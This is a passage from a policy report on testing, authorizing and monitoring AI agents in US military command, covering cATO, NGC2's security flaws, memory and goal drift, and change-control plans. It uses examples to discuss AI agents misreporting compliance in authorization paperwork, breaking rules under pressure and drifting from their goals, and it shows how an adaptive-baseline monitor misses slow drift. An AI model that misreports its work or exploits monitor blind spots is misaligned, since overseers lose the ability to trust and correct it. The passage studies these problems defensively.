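The pipeline's ability to catch a problem depends on how the problem arises:

| Case | What the pipeline and monitoring examine | Would they notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A patch to the control loop | Components, coding errors, resistance to simulated attacks | Yes |
| A new tool that reads the fuel database | The same, plus the new connection and access rights | Yes if a developer adds it through the pipeline; perhaps not if a user switches it on |
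| Harm done with permitted access | Records of ordinary, authorized tool calls | Probably not, unless someone has written a rule for it |

Under the criteria, teams are to manage their settings as code, so that a new connection passes through the same gates as a patch, and to use software that tracks access rights. A developer who connects the agent to the fuel database by changing that code would trigger the scans and probably a security review. But if an officer can make the same connection in the agent's settings menu, a pipeline that checks only code would miss it.

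Even when the pipeline detects the new tool, it checks only whether the connection is secure. A scan would not show whether the fuel figures were six days old, or whether the agent had started reading them instead of the maintenance records and was making worse proposals as a result.

The third case is the hardest. Suppose the headquarters lets the agent reschedule routine fuel deliveries without approval. The agent postpones a delivery to a field hospital by two days to free tankers for the river crossing, and the hospital's generators run out of fuel. The log would contain only authorized actions, as it would for a hijacked agent that stays within its permissions.

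The cATO criteria require teams to monitor for unusual behavior and insider threats, so an alert might sound if the agent rescheduled 300 deliveries in an hour or copied the whole database, but a single postponed delivery looks routine. To catch it, someone who understands the mission has to write a rule, such as one that blocks any delay of more than 12 hours to a medical unit. The software that enforces security rules could also enforce this one, but the criteria don't require such a rule.

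### Adoption so far

The Army introduced its first two cATO systems in late 2024, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Army Officials Launch New Way to Constantly Monitor Risks*. Nett Warrior gives combat leaders a shared digital picture of the battlefield, and Gabriel Nimbus stores and analyzes large amounts of data. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer at the time, had worked on the idea with a small team since about 2019. Seven other programs had asked whether they qualified.

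Garciga said a qualifying team could "move as fast as you want" as long as "you stay in that box". Engineers can define those limits fairly clearly for a code repository, but less easily for an agent that can be given a data source through a menu.

The U.S. Army's December 2024 memorandum, *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate*, set criteria for moving from ATO to cATO. A related U.S. Army plan (2024) requires software that already has an ATO to move to a certified development platform at its next renewal or within 365 days, whichever is later. The Department of Defense software plan for 2025 and 2026 also includes a task to increase the use of continuous authorization.

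Katie Arrington, acting Pentagon chief information officer in 2025, called ATOs "archaic" and tried to replace much of the process. In April 2025 she announced what became the Software Fast Track, which was to use AI tools to shorten approvals that took months or years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that implementation was due to begin in June.

That September, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as a replacement for the RMF. Officials complained that the old framework relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The new construct has five phases and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and a focus on the most critical controls. But its official chart, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk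 Management Construct*, matches every phase to steps from the old framework:

| New phase | RMF steps |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorize |
| Operations | Monitor |

An official still accepts the security risk, now in the onboarding phase. The "test" phase assesses security, so a program office's report that its agent passed may mislead a commander. Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive reform so far but too new to judge. It seems likely to help cloud software most, and Carroll doubts that it will help a company seeking its first authorization much.

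The Army went further in October 2026 with Project Gatekeeper, which lets vendors submit code to its pipeline before they have a contract and learn in near-real time whether it passes. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that Gabe Chiulli, the acting Army chief information officer, wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes. The Army plans to add advanced AI models to help decide which flaws to fix first. Its chief software architect said the aim was to make the process more accessible without weakening the requirements.

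### The Army's warning about its own prototype

A year earlier, in an internal memo dated September 5, 2025, Chiulli had told the Army to treat Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) as "very high risk". NGC2 is a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and said it had one working in a field test within eight weeks.

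*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reports that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that no log recorded what users did. The platform also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

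Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which could be true even if the applications running alongside it had many. Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army decide which weaknesses to fix first, and the Army said it had mitigated several of the risks.

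The replies are plausible, because prototypes have faults and an Army official found these before the platform reached the whole force. But the missing access limits and logs are basic protections, and without logs nobody could check afterward whether an intruder had exploited the faults.

The prototype also shows that security is separate from mission performance. The same month, Anduril reported that soldiers using NGC2 fired 26 live artillery missions and were much faster than crews with the older equipment. If that account is accurate, a commander could reasonably have wanted the system while a security official reasonably refused it.

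In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer for NGC2, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By August, every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the platform, an Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. The quarantine was a success if an attacker had compromised the application, but otherwise soldiers lost a working tool in the middle of an exercise, and operational testers should count that loss.

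### Agents that prepare the paperwork

In 2026, the Pentagon began a pilot in which AI agents do some of the work of obtaining an ATO. GovCIO Media reported that Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, told an industry conference that generative AI could handle many compliance tasks that now require people to type "massive pages of documents". Stanley said an ATO can take as long as two years, by which time the software or AI model is out of date.

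Agents should be good at writing authorization documents, since much of the work is describing the same system in different templates, but they may save less time than officials hope. Carroll found no government data on how long each stage takes, but practitioners reported that newcomers lose the most time early on, when they have to find an official and learn what that official wants. Suppose an authorization takes 24 months, and the program spends ten on those early tasks, four on writing and ten waiting for assessment and a decision. An agent that wrote every document instantly would save only four months, or about 17 percent. The wait could grow if programs used agents to submit more packages to the same few officials.

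AI-written documents could also make the decision worse. Carroll reports that overstretched officials often treat complete, familiar-looking documents as a sign that a program is careful, but an AI agent can produce such documents for a careless program too. For example, it might read a policy that requires the headquarters to keep logs for a year and write that the control is in place, when the server deletes them after 30 days.

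The Pentagon can reduce this risk by linking each statement to evidence that a machine collects directly, such as the server's deletion setting. The September 2026 Department of War instruction already requires machine-readable evidence about how teams build and secure software. The pilot's managers could also plant false statements in a few packages and count how many the human reviewers catch.

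### Whether to assess a system before it runs

Reformers disagree about how much checking should come before authorization. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary, has proposed skipping all compliance work before authorization. Carroll rejects this because financial penalties can't make up for the loss of sensitive data from a system that nobody assessed.

Carroll would keep an initial assessment but make it shorter and more predictable. Officials would publish a list of critical controls, and a system that met them could enter service. Automated AI red teams would then attack it continuously, and these attacks would replace the checklist for the remaining controls. Other parts of the military would presume that an authorized system was adequate, except in a list of especially dangerous cases such as nuclear command and control.

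The case for faster authorization is strong when a fix is already waiting. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had caused the deaths of a group of civilians while "critical fixes" awaited authorization. The fixes addressed problems already known from operation, so the example mainly supports faster updates, which cATO can provide. It is weaker support for allowing a completely unexamined system onto a network.

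Carroll's own evidence complicates the case for keeping the initial assessment. If assessors often complete checklists without understanding the technology, which Carroll calls "compliance theater", the assessment may catch few problems. The NGC2 memo suggests that a capable official can catch many, although Chiulli's findings came after the prototype was in use. Automated red teams could help, but Carroll acknowledges that they can be inaccurate and that people may trust them too much.

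An initial assessment seems worth keeping for the force-allocation agent because nobody can take back a convoy schedule once an enemy has it. An assessor could check the most important items, such as access limits, logs and outgoing connections, in a few days. An agent that formats public documents on an isolated network could reasonably start with less checking.

Congress has meanwhile tried to speed up authorization while keeping the review. Section 1521 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires deadlines for authorization decisions, written reasons for delays and a way for programs to appeal. Officials previously faced no consequences for delaying a decision, so this could change their behavior if the Pentagon enforces the deadlines.

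### What operational testers can use

A good cATO program collects data that operational testers have long struggled to obtain. Under the Department of War instruction, they are to accept automated test results, security scans, performance data and telemetry (data a system reports about its own operation) if the evidence has "sufficient operational fidelity". They must still evaluate data from joint test events themselves.

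Logs of real requests are far more useful than security scans for judging how well a headquarters plans with the agent. Suppose the agent handles 900 requests in 90 days, and 150 of them rely on status reports more than six hours old. Officers reject or amend 45 of those 150 proposals, or 30 percent, but only 30 of the other 750, or 4 percent. This difference is a reason for testers to write scenarios with old reports next. It doesn't prove that old reports cause bad proposals, since officers may be more suspicious of proposals based on them.

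Security logs alone may not give testers enough information. They typically record who used which database and when, but testers also need to know what the database returned, which notes the agent read and what the officer decided. The instruction requires teams to record the AI models and versions they use to generate or test software, but this doesn't clearly cover the model that runs inside the agent. The program office should add the missing items, including the agent's model and version, to the logging requirements before engineers build the agent.

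Fast rollback (restoring an earlier version) also helps testers because it limits the harm from faults they miss. If staff take 40 days to notice that an update has made the agent's proposals worse, and a repair under an ordinary ATO takes another 60, the headquarters has a bad agent for 100 days. Restoring the old version in ten minutes would cut that to 40 days, and the staff would have to notice the fault sooner to cut it further.

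Restoring the old code doesn't necessarily restore the agent's memory or a model that the vendor has replaced, so testers should rehearse a rollback during the operational test. They could install a deliberately faulty version without warning the staff, time how long the staff take to notice and restore the old one, and check that the restored agent behaves like the one they tested.

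## When changes after fielding make test results out of date

A quick rollback helps only if someone knows the agent has changed. Testers usually learn of changes from the configuration record, which lists the software versions, settings and connections that make up a fielded system. This practice assumes that test results stay valid for the fielded system until someone declares a change to its configuration, which triggers new tests. Richard and colleagues call this assumption "evidence currency."

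The rule suits a radio, which works on Friday as it did on Monday unless an engineer alters it. The invented approval for the force-allocation agent follows the same rule, because it lapses if the model, tools or databases change. Suppose the headquarters has also stopped clearing the agent's memory every night, because officers want it to remember which companies report late. The table applies the rule to four changes:

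| Change | Would the configuration record show it? |
|---|---|
| A new model behind the same interface | Yes, if the vendor announces it |
| A new data source | Yes, if engineers add it; perhaps not if an officer switches it on |
| A month of accumulated memory | No |
| A new enemy tactic | No |

A vendor can change a model's behavior without replacing the model by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the vendor gives it. After the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in 2025, AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that such an edit was the cause. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", so a vendor might not report a reworded prompt.

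Even when the record lists a data source, it may not show a change in the data. For example, if the owners of the fuel database start updating it weekly instead of daily, the agent's configuration stays the same.

Memory is harder to track because the agent writes it during normal work. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with observations, and the relieving officer can't tell which are which. The force-allocation agent might turn two late reports into a note that the 2nd transport company is unreliable, then avoid that company for weeks.

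A new enemy tactic can make results out of date without changing the agent at all. In the earlier example, officers rejected or amended 30 percent of proposals based on status reports more than six hours old and 4 percent of the others. About 17 percent of proposals relied on old reports, so the overall rate was about 8 percent. If enemy jamming raises the share of old reports to 60 percent:

0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 4% ≈ 20 percent

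### The 30-day rule

New models will arrive often if the Pentagon follows its January 2026 AI strategy. The strategy directs the Pentagon's AI office to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that allows "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). It also makes this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

Read strictly, the rule requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days. It doesn't require every headquarters to switch, so a commander could keep an older model while testers examine its replacement.

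The strategy argues mainly that AI models are improving so fast that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". It describes military AI as a race and calls for updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. It lists testing among the "blockers" to remove and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without estimating either risk.

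Progress since January has been mixed. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both became available on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT arrived about two months later than *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) had reported. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. Adding a new vendor probably takes longer than updating an existing one, so these delays are weak evidence about whether the Pentagon can meet the 30-day rule.

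The Pentagon has also replaced the models in systems already in use. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other vendors' models by September, including all Maven work. Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Users are good judges of speed, but their preferences are weak evidence that the new models give sounder recommendations.

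Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects. They also write that the June presidential memorandum requires deployment of new models within a month, but the memorandum's public text contains no such deadline. It gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures for "rapid onboarding", and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies the same time to submit standardized test methods for review.

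Authorization is another obstacle. Courtney finds that an authorization to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services studied. The Barrier Removal Board can clear individual delays, but Courtney notes that it doesn't give one service a standing way to accept a model that another has approved.

### What testing fits into 30 days

The estimates below are for one agent. Each run takes ten minutes, up to 100 copies can run at once, and an officer takes 15 minutes to judge a proposal.

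| Test of the new model | Time needed | Fits into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios that software can score, five runs each | Under 2 hours | Yes |
| Every attack that worked before | About a day | Yes |
| A month of 300 recorded requests, with memory | 50 hours | Yes |
| 200 open-ended proposals, each judged by three officers | 50 hours per officer | Yes |
| A search for new attacks | Two weeks | Yes, once |
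| Live trials with the headquarters staff | A week, plus months to arrange | Only if an exercise is already planned |
| Three months of observed use | 90 days | No |
| A new ATO | Three to six months or longer | No |

Each run with memory starts from the notes the previous run left, so testers can't do these runs in parallel, and testing takes longer. The replay also leaves out how officers would have responded to the new model's proposals, and those responses would have affected the model's later notes.

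Testers can evaluate a good model fairly well in 30 days, but the vendor probably can't fix a bad one in that time. If the red team finds a serious weakness in the third week, the vendor has to correct it and the testers have to start again. Installing the model on a classified network also takes up some of the 30 days.

Testers could gain time by starting work on a model before its public release. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing program. If the agency shares its findings with program offices, those offices could spend more of the 30 days testing their own tools and missions.

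The number of agents is a bigger constraint. The panel in the table needs 150 officer-hours. If 100 important agents used the same model and it changed, their panels would need 15,000 hours, or about 94 officers working full time for a month. The Pentagon would have to stagger the changes or reserve full panels for the agents that could do the most harm.

### The risk of keeping the old model

A model that a headquarters keeps because it passed its tests may now be worse than the alternatives. Michael raised this concern about the Pentagon's former reliance on a single vendor, whose model might have fallen behind.

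Suppose officers would accept 92 percent of the old model's proposals and 96 percent of the new one's. At ten requests a day, waiting 60 days to switch would produce 24 more unacceptable proposals (4 percent of 600). Officers would catch some of them, but the delay still has a downside.

An old model can also become less secure as attackers study it longer and share what works. A vendor may fix a weakness only in its newer models, or stop running the old one. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which many advanced models broke rules under pressure to achieve a result, and newer generations did not reliably do better.

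Testers should therefore run the old and new models on the same scenarios and attacks. If they test only the new model, they will find faults and may recommend waiting to field it, although the old model could have more.

### Experiments on drift and memory

Goal drift is an agent's gradual move away from the goal its users gave it. Richard and colleagues cite experiments by Arike and colleagues (2025) and Hung and colleagues (2026) in which agents drifted under pressure from their surroundings, in long contexts or during extended deliberation. In tests by Rana and colleagues (2025), the user changed the goal partway through a conversation. Agents could have a high overall success rate and still adapt slowly or repeat a lot of unnecessary work.

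Testers looking for goal drift need to see what the agent read before its priorities changed, because a sensible change of priorities can look the same as a misunderstanding of the commander's intent.

Dabas and colleagues (2026) studied memory more directly by varying the contents of an agent's memory while keeping its environment and tools the same. They compared the results with those of an agent without memory. According to Richard and colleagues, the experiment showed that accumulated memory can change an agent's behavior. None of this research used military command tasks, so a headquarters can't use it to predict how quickly its own agent will drift.

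Testers could use the same method on the force-allocation agent by running 200 scenarios with three sets of notes:

| Memory | Acceptable proposals |
|---|---|
| Empty, as in the original test | 186 |
| All notes from a month of service | 171 |
| The same notes without those about the 2nd company | 184 |

In this invented result, the notes about one company caused most of the decline. Deleting them may not be enough, because the agent may have used them to write other notes, such as a summary that recommends avoiding the company's whole depot. Engineers can trace these effects only if the agent records the source of each note as it writes. Richard and colleagues find that deployed systems seldom record this.

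### Finding a change that nobody declared

Testers can start with a regression set, a fixed group of scenarios that they rerun after each change and at regular intervals. They run each scenario several times before fielding, because an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. They should run the set on a separate copy of the agent, so that the scenarios don't enter the live agent's memory. They can load a month of the live agent's notes into the copy to check how those notes affect the results.

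Testers should compare the old and new models' results scenario by scenario. Suppose the old model passes 180 of 200 scenarios on all five runs and the new one passes 184. The new model may have passed 12 scenarios that the old one failed, and failed eight that the old one passed. Testers should rerun those eight to rule out bad luck, then look for a common cause, such as flooded roads.

A fixed set can't reveal problems with situations it doesn't contain, so the headquarters also needs to monitor the agent in service. Most existing monitoring checks whether the incoming data have changed, for example whether more reports arrive late. Monitoring the agent's actions as well means tracking which tools it calls, in what order and how often. This could show that the agent has started skipping the maintenance database even if its inputs look normal.

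The monitor needs a baseline to compare against. Richard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shukla in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected several kinds of unusual behavior faster than fixed thresholds did. An adaptive baseline updates itself from recent behavior, which reduces false alarms when the headquarters becomes busier but can also hide slow change.

Suppose the agent skips the maintenance database in 5 percent of runs at first, and this share rises by one percentage point a week. The monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four and sounds an alarm if the difference reaches five points:

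Week 10: 15% − average of 11%, 12%, 13% and 14% = 2.5 points

Week 26: 31% − average of 27%, 28%, 29% and 30% = 2.5 points

The alarm never sounds, although after six months the agent skips the database about six times as often as it did in the test. A monitor that always compared the agent with the original 5 percent would sound the alarm in week 5. The headquarters should use both kinds of monitor, because the adaptive baseline is better at detecting sudden changes when normal activity varies.

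To find out whether an alarm came from a change in the agent or in its surroundings, testers can keep a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and starting memory from the original test, and regularly give it the same requests as the fielded agent. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy choose the same transport company for 176 of 200 requests, which shows the normal variation. If the fielded agent and the frozen copy agree on only 140, the fielded agent's accumulated notes have probably changed its choices.

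That change could be an improvement. Officers should review the 60 disagreements without knowing which agent made each proposal. If they prefer the fielded agent's choices, its notes are helping.

If the fielded agent and the frozen copy both start making worse proposals, the likely cause is a change in the requests, the data or the enemy's behavior. But if both use a model on the vendor's server, a change to that model could also be the cause, so the frozen copy needs a version that the vendor can't alter. The frozen copy may also look up records that the fielded agent never requested, so testers need a saved copy of the databases as well as the logs.

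### Releasing a new model in stages

A staged release limits the harm from faults the tests missed. In the first stage, often called shadow running, the new model receives real requests but the staff see only the old model's proposals. In the second, the new model handles a small share of the work. If it meets criteria the testers set beforehand, it takes over the rest.

The second stage can be too small to reveal much. Suppose the new model makes a bad proposal 5 percent of the time. Over two weeks, a headquarters with ten requests a day would send it 14 requests if it handled a tenth of the work, and 140 in shadow running:

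Chance of at least one bad proposal in 14 requests = 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent

Chance in 140 requests = 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent

A small headquarters should therefore rely more on shadow running. It still needs the second stage, because shadow running can't show how officers respond to the new model.

The old model must stay installed and authorized until the release is complete, or staff will have nothing to restore. Technicians should also save the agent's memory before the switch. Otherwise, if staff restore the old model, it could use mistaken notes left by the new one.

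### A change plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some changes before they make them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, testing and installing them. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

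Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it each year on images from newer scanners. Its plan might require each version to catch at least 95 percent of strokes in a secret set of scans, with false alarms on no more than 10 percent of healthy patients. The plan would also explain how the company will check that the software still works with older scanners. Any version that meets these conditions can go straight to hospitals. If the company wants the software to find tumors too, it has to apply again.

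The FDA's guidance supports this approach. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance calls for secret test data, and FDA slides on a 2024 draft guidance for all devices call for defining acceptance criteria in advance. The same draft recommended that a plan contain "only a limited number" of changes, according to FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change*.

A similar plan could make the 30-day rule workable for the force-allocation agent, because officials would settle the tests and pass marks before a new model arrived. It would also need triggers for changes that nobody planned:

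| Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|
| A new model from the same vendor | Regression set, officer panel, old and new attacks, then staged release |
| A new read-only data source | Scenarios in which the source is late, wrong or unavailable |
| The fielded agent and frozen copy agree 10 points less often than two runs of the copy do | Officers review the disagreements and, if necessary, restore clean memory |
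| More than 30 percent of proposals rely on reports over six hours old | New scenarios with late reports |
| Intelligence about a new form of enemy deception | A red-team trial within a week |
| 90 days since the last full test | Approval expires unless testers renew it |
| Permission to change a database or move fighting units | A new operational test, because the change is outside the plan |

The expiry date covers changes that the other triggers miss. Testers should set all the thresholds before fielding, because a program manager with a deadline could later argue that almost any change is minor.

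The medical precedent has limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most of the more than 1,250 AI devices the FDA had authorized used fixed algorithms and that none used generative AI. The FDA released a discussion paper on generative devices in August 2026, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that it is not guidance. The discussion paper contains 26 questions, some about agents.

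The stroke software's manufacturer decides when to retrain its model, but a program office depends on a vendor that may change a commercial model for reasons unrelated to the military. The FDA is considering a similar problem. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* notes that manufacturers may have to monitor both their product and the commercial model it is built on.

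Doctors can often confirm later whether a patient had a stroke, so the manufacturer can measure whether an update helped, but a headquarters rarely learns whether a different transport company would have been better. The agent's pass marks would therefore depend more on officers' opinions. An enemy could also deliberately create conditions that the plan left out.

The FDA also does not make or use the devices it reviews, and it can keep an unapproved one off the market. The Pentagon would be writing a plan for an agent it wants to use itself. The Barrier Removal Board could probably waive the triggers for most agents to meet the 30-day deadline.
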